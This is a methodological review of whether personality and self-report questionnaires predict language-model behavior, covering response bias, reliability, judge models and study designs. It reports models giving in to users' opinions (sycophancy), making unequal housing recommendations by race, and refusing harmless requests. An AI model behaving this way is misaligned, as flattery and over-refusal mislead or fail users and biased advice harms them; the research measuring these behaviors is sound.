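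Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report in *Probable but Not Valid* that they did not reverse-score the models' answers to reverse-keyed items in their earlier ranking of models as simulated survey respondents, and that correcting this error moved the top model to tenth place.

Gupta and colleagues' published scores may have the same problem. With the lettered options reversed, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4.0 on neuroticism, with no variation across 60 items, 27 of which are reverse-keyed. The most likely explanation is that the model chose "moderately accurate" every time and that the answers were averaged without reversing those for the reverse-keyed items. If so, the 4.0 measures agreement, and some of the large differences between prompts reflect how readily each one produced agreement.

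Models can also be biased toward answering "no" rather than toward agreeing. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five chose the second option more often when it was worded as "no". When Braun asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still leaned toward "no". The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Braun used one wording per condition and no personality items, so the result doesn't predict how models will answer a questionnaire.

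### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They gave the 300-item inventory to 56 models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

Their test uses the correlation between F and R across respondents. Anxious people agree that they worry and disagree that they stay calm, so if real differences in the trait dominate, the correlation is negative. If response bias dominates, the correlation is positive, because respondents who give high numbers to one set of items also give high numbers to the other.

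The correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + ρ)/2 to convert a correlation ρ into the share of systematic variation due to response bias. This share is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them still left correlations of +.55 to +.74. The biases went in both directions, so acquiescence alone can't explain them.

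The percentages are ratios, so they would also be high if models had only moderate biases but barely differed in the traits. That could easily happen with human personality items, some of which make little sense for a chatbot ("I like to go to parties"). A scale about refusing requests might show larger real differences. Meyer and colleagues didn't test such a scale, and their study was exploratory, with no preregistered hypotheses.

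They also examined 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. Across all 29 measures, they compared the share of reverse-keyed items with how strongly the items correlated with one another, the usual sign of a reliable scale. The two correlated at −.95 for models and −.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, models had a Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability coefficient, of .85 to .96, while established human questionnaires typically have .70 to .90. On balanced scales, the items hardly correlated.

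A high alpha is weak evidence that a caution scale measures caution in language models, unless the scale is balanced. A stable, recognizable profile is not enough either. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, a classifier identified with 81–83% accuracy which of nine models had produced a set of answers, but a stable response bias would also make a model recognizable.

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in open-weight models under all ten combinations of prompting conditions they tried. These varied whether earlier items stayed in view, whether they used text or token probabilities, and the order of the options. Among open-weight models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait. Proprietary models averaged about half the bias of open-weight ones (.23 against .48), but still more than the average human respondent (.09).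 The human average is a demanding comparison because averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual quirks. Compared with a typical individual, the proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

### What an unstable score does to the correlation

Averaging scores over several prompts reduces the effects of the instruction and option labels as well as the randomness of sampling. Repeating the same prompt, as Contreras did, reduces only the randomness. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging over prompts, but they haven't tested whether it makes the scores more accurate. It wouldn't remove a bias that a model shows under every prompt, because removing that bias requires a balanced key.

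Noise that remains in the score usually makes a real relationship harder to detect. Lin explains that the correlation between a score and an outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If caution scores from two equivalent prompts correlate at .40, their correlation with refusal rates can't exceed about .63, even if the true relationship is perfect and the refusal rates contain no error. A true correlation of .20 would shrink to about .13, and the chance of detecting it with 25 models would fall from 16% to about 9%.

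Response bias can weaken a correlation even more. If it accounts for 85% of the variation in scores on a scale with no reverse-keyed items, and is unrelated to refusals, a true correlation of .20 between the trait and refusals shrinks to about .08.

A null result from one prompt is thus weak evidence against a link between caution and refusals. But the same instability makes a false positive more likely when a researcher tries several prompts in search of a significant result, because the tests overlap less. With five equivalent prompts and no true relationship, the chance of at least one significant result is about 10% if scores from different prompts correlate at .90, and about 20% if they correlate at .40.

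The researcher could instead average the five scores for each model and run one test, which would keep the false-positive rate at 5%. If the prompt effects are independent, the reliability would rise from .40 to .77, and a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .18.

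## What counts as the behavior, and who scores it?

Even a stable trait score can predict one kind of behavior and fail to predict another. Researchers have used at least five kinds of criterion for language models, listed here with an example for caution:

- another questionnaire (a second scale about willingness to take risks)
- a choice in a vignette, a short description of a situation with fixed options (help a user whose purpose is unclear, or ask a question first)
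- a laboratory game (take $8 for certain, or a 50% chance of $20)
- open-ended text (answer or refuse a request about killing a frozen program)
- conduct in deployment (the refusal rate in real users' conversations)

Behavior in deployment is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is hard to compare across models because they have different users. One model may refuse more often only because it receives more dubious requests. A game is easy to score exactly but may have little to do with how a model treats its users.

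### Four measures of caution

In the caution study, a researcher could defend at least four measures of cautious behavior. The table gives invented results for four models.

| Model (caution score) | Refuses harmless requests | Adds a warning to its answers | Takes a certain payment over a gamble | Asks before deleting a user's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4.2) | 2% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| B (3.6) | 6% | 45% | 80% | 85% |
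| C (3.0) | 4% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| D (2.4) | 9% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Rank correlation with caution score | −.8 | +1 | −.4 | 0 |

Each model is the most cautious on one of the measures. The last row shows the correlation between the models' ranks on each measure and their ranks on the questionnaire. These correlations range from +1, which is perfect prediction, to a strong relationship in the wrong direction. Such differences can have ordinary causes. For example, a developer may train a model to answer with a warning instead of refusing, which raises one measure and lowers another. If a researcher ran all four tasks and reported only the one that matched the questionnaire, readers would see only the +1.

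*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured the risk preferences of 54 models using two questionnaires, two sets of lotteries and several tasks based on personal dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to start a new career. It analyzed the 29 models that answered competently and consistently enough. Questionnaire scores predicted how risky the models' written advice was, but lottery choices did not. Most Anthropic models looked relatively willing to take risks on the questionnaire but relatively unwilling in the high-stakes lotteries. A researcher who had used only lotteries as the criterion would have concluded that the questionnaire did not predict behavior.

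Questionnaire scores were modestly linked to written advice. For each additional point on the 7-point questionnaire, models recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. At the models' lowest reasoning setting, the link was not statistically detectable. Among people, the same questionnaire predicted which advice they preferred to receive, but not how risky their own written advice was.

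One problem with lotteries is specific to language models. When the prize was $10, many models treated the choice as an arithmetic problem and picked the option with the higher expected value, so their scores barely differed. Scores differed more with prizes of $1,000 or more, but these differences didn't predict the advice either.

Games can suffer from the same response biases as questionnaires. If the gamble is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will look risk-seeking. The apparent consistency of models' choices vanished when the risky option changed position between problems, as it did with the balanced questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues tested. Fish and colleagues guarded against this bias by swapping the two options in half of the repetitions.

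### Questionnaires that predict other questionnaires

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reported criterion validity for many of the 18 models they tested. They gave each model a 300-item personality inventory under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer scale. They then correlated the scores with 11 external measures. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

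All 11 measures were self-report scales, so they recorded only how the model rated statements. Two covered mood, four aggression, three values and two creativity. In the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with valuing conformity and .59 with valuing security.

These results support the claim that larger models trained to follow instructions describe themselves coherently under a given prompt. For example, a character who claims to be kind also denies hitting people. A tendency to agree with everything can't easily explain this, because extraversion correlated positively with good moods and negatively with bad ones. Models without instruction training answered in the same format but mostly failed the test.

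But scores on the two scales could be related for reasons other than the trait. Serapio-García and colleagues reused each combination of biography, instruction and answer scale for every test, so a prompt that pushed answers up or down could affect both scores. The items also overlap in meaning. "I get along with others" conflicts with "I get into fights", so a model can give consistent answers based on language alone, without any tendency to behave well or badly.

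Psychologists call the first problem *common method bias*, which occurs when two measures correlate partly because the researcher collected them in the same way. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledged this risk and added a task with a different format. They had the largest model from each of four families write social media posts as 2,250 personas. The prompt for each persona set one trait to one of nine levels with adjectives such as "anxious" and qualifiers such as "extremely". A separate program estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated .67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in research on people.

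The posts rule out a shared answer scale as the explanation, but not a shared prompt, because the same character description preceded both the questionnaire and the posts. If questionnaire scores correlate .90 with the prompted level of a trait and the posts correlate .75 with it, the scores and posts will correlate about .68 with each other (.90 × .75) even if the prompt is their only connection. The reported correlations with the prompted level are close to these. In nearly all the models tested, they averaged .80 or higher for questionnaire scores and were .68 to .82 for the posts. The comparison is rough, since these are rank correlations and cover only the characters for whom the prompt set the trait. Still, the prompt could account for most or all of the .67 correlation between scores and posts.

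Fish and colleagues' result is better evidence that a questionnaire can predict open-ended text, because they compared different models without assigning personas and because written advice has little in common with a rating scale.

Similar content can raise a correlation even when the formats differ. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) pairs its behavioral tasks with a general personality inventory that never mentions risk and a risk scale that includes items about gambling. If only the gambling items predicted behavior in a gambling task, the scale would be closer to a statement of intention than to a measure of a broad trait. The caution study has the same ambiguity, because an item about declining requests nearly describes the criterion task.

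### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality without assigning personas. They compared the scores with behavior in three tasks that resemble ordinary use:

- For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman named Kelly and half for a man named Joseph. A program counted gender-stereotyped words.
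- For racism, the model recommended neighborhoods in ten US cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The score was the difference in the neighborhoods' socioeconomic conditions.
- For morality, the model gave advice on 227 dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

The tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, sexism scores correlated .47 with racism scores. But the correlations between tests and behavior ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. Models that wrote more stereotyped letters or made more unequal housing recommendations tended to score *lower* on sexism or racism.

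Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. A developer who relied on the questionnaire could then choose the more biased model. The evidence for this is limited because only 16 models could do the behavioral tasks. With 16 models, a correlation must reach about .50 to be significant, so a weak correlation in this study is compatible with a moderate true relationship in either direction.

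The behavioral scores also depend on debatable definitions. The sexism score uses odds ratios, which compare how common a type of word is in letters for women and for men. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The list of "communal" words, a category counted as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" is also a possessive, a letter about a woman gets a higher communal count than the same letter about a man. If two 300-word letters differed only in their pronouns, and each had eight possessive pronouns and ten other communal words, the odds ratio for communal words would be 1.85. The sexism score, which averages five categories, would be 1.17. The models' scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75.

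The housing score may partly measure knowledge of American cities, though unequal recommendations disadvantage Black users whatever the cause. A model can't steer anyone to a worse neighborhood if it can't tell the neighborhoods apart, and Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, had a score near zero. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose steadily from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Larger models also tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire, so model size could produce a negative correlation between the two scores without any direct link between a model's answers about race and its recommendations.

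The test scores were unstable too. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, models kept an average of only 58% to 65% of their answers, depending on the test. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test. Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test, but it kept all of them when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, so it was probably choosing options by their position in the list. A score produced that way doesn't measure racism, whichever behavioral task it is compared with.

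### More than 150 ways to score one game

Psychologists have had the same problem with a common laboratory measure of aggression, the Competitive Reaction Time Task. A participant competes with an opponent, usually fictitious, to press a button first, and the winner punishes the loser with a blast of noise. The participant sets the volume and length of the blast. A researcher can score aggression as the average volume, the average length, the two multiplied together, the first blast only, or the number of very loud blasts.

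Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, counted at least 13 ways of calculating the score. When they applied the published methods to data from three studies, significance levels and effect sizes varied greatly between methods. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a later review's count of over 150 scoring strategies.

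Different ways of scoring a task don't necessarily produce very different results. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* found that the task's correlations with personality traits varied only slightly with the scoring. This is compatible with Elson and colleagues' findings, because different summaries of the same noise blasts can overlap heavily, and a small change can move a borderline result across the significance threshold.

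*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the flexibility as a way to test a wide range of hypotheses. That is a good reason for having several scores, but it doesn't justify choosing among them after seeing the results. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues describe the scoring as still unstandardized and propose a method derived from data.

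Researchers can also design entirely different tests of the same hypothesis. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy and colleagues (2020) asked up to 15 research teams to design their own studies of five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit attitudes. They randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even the hypothesis with the most consistent results had effects from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations (correlations of roughly −.18 to +.13). Landy and colleagues attributed almost none of the variation to the teams' skill in designing materials.

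The teams in that project could have reached conflicting results without p-hacking, even if each had chosen one reasonable design in advance and reported it honestly. A single criterion task therefore supports a conclusion only about that task, and a claim that caution scores predict cautious behavior in general requires several tasks.

### The judge as another choice

To label open-ended responses, the researcher has to either choose a judge model, its instructions and its categories, or recruit human raters.

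Different judges sometimes agree closely. Fish and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to decide which of two responses gave riskier advice, then repeated part of the scoring with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The new rankings of the 29 models correlated with the original ranking at .96 or higher. Jung and colleagues checked 100 responses and found that GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 88% of the time.

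High agreement is less reassuring when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model refuses 3% of harmless requests. The judge correctly labels 90% of the refusals and mislabels 2% of the answers as refusals, so it is right about 98% of the time. The measured refusal rate will be 4.6%, and 42% of the responses labeled as refusals will be answers. If the judge tends to mislabel answers with long warnings as refusals, and models with high caution scores write more warnings, the judge's errors will create a correlation between caution scores and measured refusal rates.

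In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions in social science. Using various prompts, they had 18 language models perform 37 text-labeling tasks from earlier research. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from reference labels.

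Their term *LLM hacking* covers any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher configured the model, whether or not the researcher meant to mislead. Ordinary p-hacking changes the analysis, while LLM hacking changes the data, and a study can suffer from both. Baumann and colleagues distinguish two quantities:

- *Risk* is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives a wrong conclusion.
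- *Feasibility* means that at least one reasonable configuration gives a particular wrong conclusion.

If three of ten reasonable configurations give misleading results, a researcher who picks one in good faith has a 30% risk of being misled. Hacking is also feasible, because a researcher could try all ten and report one of the three, which matters to a reader who suspects that this happened.

The average risk was about 31% for the most capable models tested and 50% for the smallest. Feasibility was much higher. At least one configuration gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Where there was a true effect, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

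The 31% figure includes missed effects, which were more common than false positives, so it isn't comparable to the 5% false-positive rate of an ordinary test. Errors were concentrated among borderline results. The error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to .05, but a few different labels could also reverse the reference conclusion in those cases.

The risk varied from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some configurations on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for task characteristics. A researcher therefore can't infer the risk of labeling refusals from Baumann and colleagues' tasks. Direct refusals are probably easy to recognize, but indirect ones may be as hard to classify as political ideology.

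With just 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers combined human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought the rate down to the intended level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

In the caution study, 100 human labels would give four per model, far too few to estimate a refusal rate of 3%. With a larger human-labeled sample, a researcher could check whether the judge makes more errors on some models' responses than on others'.

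## Why did two studies of the same behaviors reach different answers?

In September 2025, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues) reported that language models' trait scores rarely predict what the models do. In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues, an overlapping team, reported that a model's self-reports can predict its behavior about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. Both studies tested risk-taking, implicit bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion).

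The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave their models a Big Five questionnaire, and it again predicted almost nothing within models. They found their positive result with a different questionnaire, which asked about the task itself, and the result was strongest when the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation.

### Similar tasks, different questions

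The four tasks were:

- **Risk-taking:** the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the round.
- **Implicit bias:** the model sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under two group labels, such as "Black" and "White".
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then sees its own answer and rates its confidence again.
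- **Sycophancy:** the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user takes the opposite side.

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, six with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six much larger ones. They measured the Big Five traits and self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of a goal). As in the later study, varying the settings gave 27 runs per model. For each model and task, they estimated how the six trait scores related to behavior across the runs, and compared the direction of each relationship with its direction in people.

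About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people. With 12 models, six traits and five behavioral measures (two of them for honesty), there were 360 possible associations, so about 86 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 18 if the runs were independent. Some of the relationships may therefore be real, but how a trait works in people predicted their direction no better than chance.

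Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models with questions based on the theory of planned behavior. Each question named a strategy for the coming task, such as "a loss-averse strategy" in the card game. The model rated from 1 to 7 whether the strategy was a good idea (attitude), whether others expected it (subjective norm), whether the model could follow it (perceived control) and whether it intended to. Each model answered once about that strategy and once about a contrasting one, such as "a gain-seeking strategy".

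The behavioral score measured how closely the model's behavior matched the strategy named in the questions. Across seven pairs of a rating and a task, the mean within-model correlation was .25, or .40 excluding implicit bias. The Big Five correlations ranged from −.09 to .07.

### Filling in a questionnaire changes the next answer

Kocielnik and colleagues then ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model's own ratings were no longer in its context during the task.

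| Task | Rating | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. Models' self-ratings in the two arrangements were correlated (.59), but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−.02).

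| Questions before the task | Cards turned over | Answers changed to match the user |
|---|---|---|
| None in the conversation | 8.9 | 55% |
| Big Five | 13.2 | 17% |
| Specific: loss-averse, or independent judgment | 8.1 | 0% |
| Specific: gain-seeking, or deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |

Models gave in to the user more than half the time when they were asked no questions beforehand, but almost never after questions about independent judgment. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither cards nor moral dilemmas, changed both behaviors. This influence of earlier text in the conversation on what the model does next is called *priming*.

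Priming can produce a high correlation without any lasting disposition. Suppose a researcher asks a model how strongly it intends to answer harmless requests, and then sends the requests in the same conversation. The model may give a high rating and refuse less because the question suggested that the researcher wants it to answer. Real users don't begin conversations with that question. Testing this way could also make a sycophantic model look safe. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed a near-complete reversal in sycophancy between the two arrangements.

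The best evidence that a self-report can predict behavior in a separate conversation comes from the honesty task, but it depends on three models. Self-reports and behavior correlated at .86 to .97 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, but at .15 or below for seven others. When all four tasks are combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still have a clearly positive correlation.

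Assigning personas did not restore the lost correlations. With personas, the correlation in separate conversations was .09 for sycophancy and .38 for honesty, and no model that had lost its overall correlation regained it. Han and colleagues had similarly found that telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy.

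### Four changes, two of them tested

The follow-up differed from the original in at least four ways.

| Choice | Han and colleagues | Kocielnik and colleagues | Did the follow-up compare both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Big Five and self-regulation | Ratings of a named strategy, plus the Big Five | Yes, but as a package |
| Conversation | Separate | Same and separate | Yes |
| Models | 12, half of them small | 11, mostly large | No |
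| Analysis | Direction of each association | Average correlation | Not as a separate experiment |

The follow-up gave both questionnaires to the same models, so a difference in models can't explain why the specific questions did better. But the questionnaires differed in more than specificity. The specific questions came in two opposing versions, which produced a large, planned difference in both ratings and behavior, while the Big Five questionnaire had only one version. Kocielnik and colleagues call the comparison asymmetric by design, because a close match to the behavior is the advantage they wanted to test. Their design can't show how much of that advantage came from naming the task and how much from suggesting two opposite ways of doing it.

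In the paper's scatter plots for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the results form two separate clusters, one for each strategy. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between these clusters. The card game is the only task where higher ratings tend to go with more of the behavior within each cluster.

To remove the effect of a model's general habit of giving high or low ratings, Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the change in its rating between the two strategies with the change in its behavior. The correlation for intention rose from .22 to .46 in the card game but fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy. It became negative for honesty, but they don't treat that result as a valid check because the two honesty strategies aren't opposites.

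The comparison between shared and separate conversations is the cleanest, because the researchers kept the model, settings and questionnaire the same. Sharing a conversation accounts for the whole sycophancy correlation and some of the honesty correlation. It doesn't explain the difference between the questionnaires, since the Big Five failed in both arrangements.

**Models.** Only four models appear in both studies: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B. The choice of models could matter, because in the original study higher agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy among the small models and significantly more among the large ones. But the follow-up used mostly large models, and the Big Five still did not predict behavior within models, so newer or larger models alone can't explain its positive result.

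Counting the directions of correlations gives a coefficient of .01 the same weight as one of .90, while an average can depend heavily on a few strong correlations. Counting the follow-up's published same-conversation correlations as the original study did makes the two studies easier to compare. Of the follow-up's 75 correlations between specific ratings and behavior, 50 (67%) were significant, and 33 of those (66%) were positive. Without implicit bias, 33 of 42 significant correlations (79%) were positive. In the original study, 24% of the correlations for broad traits were significant, and 52% of those were positive. The follow-up had about twice as many runs per correlation, which makes significance easier to reach, but the change of statistic clearly didn't create the positive result.

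The tasks also changed somewhat. For example, the follow-up's card game had 20 rounds, and its instructions told models not to mention being an AI. Neither study tested whether these details mattered.

### How strong is the evidence against broad traits?

Both studies mainly measured whether small changes in a model's trait score go with changes in its behavior. But running the same model under slightly different settings may produce almost no real change in the trait to detect.

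In the follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues compared Big Five scores from two conversations with the same model, system prompt, temperature and random seed. The scores correlated between .01 and .10, depending on the trait, so the differences between runs were mostly noise. With scores this unreliable, even a perfect relationship between trait and behavior could produce a correlation of at most .10 to .32 across separate conversations. The specific ratings were more repeatable, correlating at .33 to .62.

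Kocielnik and colleagues argue that unreliable measurement doesn't explain the Big Five's failure, because the scales had a Cronbach's alpha of about .8 under personas. But alpha measures how consistently the items agree within a single run, not whether the model would get the same score again. Under personas, openness scores were repeatable (.61) and extraversion scores somewhat repeatable (.33), but repeatability for the other three traits remained between .06 and .17.

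Openness under personas therefore offers a fairer test. When measured in the same conversation as the behaviors, openness correlated .21 with risk-taking, −.08 with honesty and .09 with implicit bias. Each correlation is scored so that a positive value matches the prediction from human research. These results give little support to broad traits, but they rest on one trait, and about half of the openness scores in separate conversations were at the top of the scale.

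The original study probably has a similar weakness. Its statistical model adjusted for the system prompt and temperature, so the remaining differences between runs were mostly random. Han and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models gave more stable self-reports than untuned ones on most traits. Stable answers make a questionnaire look better, but they leave less variation for predicting behavior within one model.

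In the follow-up's between-model results, two of the eight Big Five slopes were significant. One was the link between neuroticism and lower risk-taking mentioned earlier, and the other linked higher openness to *more* implicit bias, the opposite of what human research predicts. The specific ratings did no better overall, with only one of seven slopes significant (.24, between intention and risk-taking). Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help with choosing a model, but 11 models are too few to establish that.

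### Picking the best rating for each task

Kocielnik and colleagues compared the questionnaires using each one's strongest correlation on each task. Before the comparison, they had also listed in their table of tasks which of the four ratings should, in theory, be most relevant to each task. Using those ratings instead gives different results.

| Task | Rating named as most relevant | Strongest specific rating | Strongest Big Five trait |
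|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Perceived control, .14 | Intention, .22 | Openness, .06 |
| Sycophancy | Subjective norm, .19 | Intention, .47 | Agreeableness, .06 |
| Honesty | Attitude, .67 | Attitude, .67 | Openness, .07 |
| Implicit bias | Intention, −.59 | Intention, −.59 | Agreeableness, −.09 |

The authors use the strongest correlation to show each questionnaire at its best. This is a fair way to compare the questionnaires, and selection can't explain which one did better. Taking the better of two unrelated Big Five traits would add only about .03 to the correlation on average, and the gap between the questionnaires for honesty is .60.

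The choice of ratings does affect the claim that models match people. With implicit bias excluded, the strongest ratings average .47, the same as the correlation between intention and behavior in people. The ratings named as most relevant average .36. Either average is defensible, but a researcher who wanted to report human-level prediction would have a reason to prefer the strongest ratings.

The paper is also inconsistent about which rating is preferable on theoretical grounds. Its table lists perceived control for risk-taking and attitude for honesty, but the task descriptions in an appendix reverse the two. For risk-taking, one rating gives a correlation of .14 and the other .02. A dated record of the main rating for each task would have settled which one to use.

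### When a negative correlation counts as success

The implicit bias result is the hardest to interpret. If intentions guided behavior, models that intended to sort words without bias should have shown less of it, and intentions should have correlated positively with the alignment score. The correlation was −.59. Ranking the questionnaires by the size of their correlations still puts the specific questions first. If the sign counts, as it does in a formula in the paper's appendix, the Big Five rank first because openness had a higher correlation, −.03.

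Kocielnik and colleagues give two reasons for including the task. First, it serves as a negative control, a test that should show no relationship, because the theory of planned behavior covers deliberate acts while the implicit-bias test is meant to capture automatic associations. Second, a negative correlation could reflect *compensatory effort*. In some studies of people, those who try hardest to suppress a bias still show it, or show more of it. Developers train models to express opposition to bias, which might produce a similar pattern.

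Both reasons are plausible, but together they can explain almost any result. A correlation near zero would have confirmed the negative control, a negative one suggests compensatory effort, and a positive one would have shown that intentions predict behavior even here. Explaining the sign of the caution correlation after seeing the result involves the same freedom.

The negative sign also has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias as 7 and its intention to sort quickly and intuitively as 3, then shows the same strong bias, .9 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever strategy the questions named. Its behavior fits the unbiased strategy poorly (.1) and the intuitive one well (.9). The higher rating goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1 even though the model's behavior never changed.

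The real results resemble this example. Models' attitude ratings shifted by about three standard deviations between the two strategies, while their behavior shifted by only 0.7. The correlation of −.59 is good evidence that models endorse unbiased sorting and then sort with bias anyway, but poor evidence for the published interpretation, which implies that a stronger intention to avoid bias goes with more bias. In the comparison between models, the slope was −.03.

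The headline average also depends on how this one task is treated. Across all seven correlations, the average is .25 with the negative sign kept and about .43 if the sign is ignored. With implicit bias left out, it is .40. Leaving the task out is reasonable because the theory doesn't cover automatic responses, but readers can't tell whether the authors would have left it out if its correlation had been +.59.

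### What survives without preregistration

Neither paper reports a preregistration. *Tracing Human-like Traits in LLMs*, an earlier version of the 2025 study, already presents the main findings, so it can't serve as a record of predictions made beforehand. Han and colleagues limited their freedom in one respect by taking the expected direction of each association from research on people, and they published their code and data. Without a dated plan, though, readers can't check which expectations, tasks and comparisons came before the results.

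The lack of preregistration matters less for some findings. The sycophancy correlation collapsed in a direct experimental comparison, and the models' average behavior changed too. Choosing different ratings or signs could not easily produce so large a difference. The advantage of specific questions within a shared conversation is also well supported, although part of it comes from suggesting a strategy to the model.

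The claim of human-level prediction is weaker because it depends on leaving out implicit bias, on which ratings the researcher averages, and on keeping the questionnaire in the model's context. Both studies offer weak support for broad traits, but their scores are noisy and their samples of models are small, so neither rules out a modest relationship across models.

For the caution study, these results are a reason to ask about the behavior of interest, such as refusing harmless requests, rather than rely on a general personality trait. The researcher should also send the requests in a new conversation, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend for any test meant to predict behavior in deployment.

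## How does the choice of models affect the result?

Language models have no equivalent of the national register from which a psychologist can, in principle, draw a random sample of adults. Researchers also don't agree on which population of models they want to describe. It could be every model available for download, the few that most people use, or every model that a developer might build. In practice, researchers test the models they can reach and afford, but an ordinary significance test treats these as independent draws from a larger population. Adding, dropping or grouping models is therefore a researcher degree of freedom, and it can change a correlation even when every score is accurate.

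### One model or one developer can carry the result

Suppose 24 of the 25 models in the caution study show no relationship between caution and refusals. Their caution scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their refusal rates average 4% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The remaining model scores 4.5 and refuses 14% of harmless requests, which puts it five standard deviations above the others' average on both measures. Including that model raises the correlation from zero to .50, which is clearly significant.

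Correlating the models' ranks instead of their raw values limits the influence of a single extreme model. Here the rank correlation would be about .12. But using ranks doesn't help when several models from one developer share an unusual pattern.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for AI agents and found that a correlation between two of them disappeared when more models were added. One test measures how often a model correctly labels harmless records of agent activity as harmless. The other measures how little of a harmful task the model completes. Across the first seven models, the rank correlation between the two was −.64, which suggested that models that complete less of a harmful task also tend to mislabel more harmless records. Across 18 models it was +.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave a correlation of at least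 .5 in either direction, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated.

Even with 18 models, the correlation depends on which ones are included. Leaving out OpenAI's six models changes it to −.22, and leaving out Meta's three changes it to +.39. Two of the Meta models labeled about 90% or more of the harmless records as unsafe and completed little of the harmful tasks, which pulled the overall correlation down.

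Leaving out one developer at a time is an easy check, which Contreras applied to 25 models from 17 developers. It can miss a result that depends on two developers together, and it doesn't correct the p-value for similarities among the remaining models.

### How many independent models are there?

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes derive from the same earlier model. If one produces cautious self-descriptions and refuses many requests, the others probably do too, so a researcher who tests all of them partly counts the same observation several times.

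The *design effect* measures the cost. It is the factor by which resemblance within families increases the variance of a correlation when the true correlation is zero. For families of equal size, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρxρy

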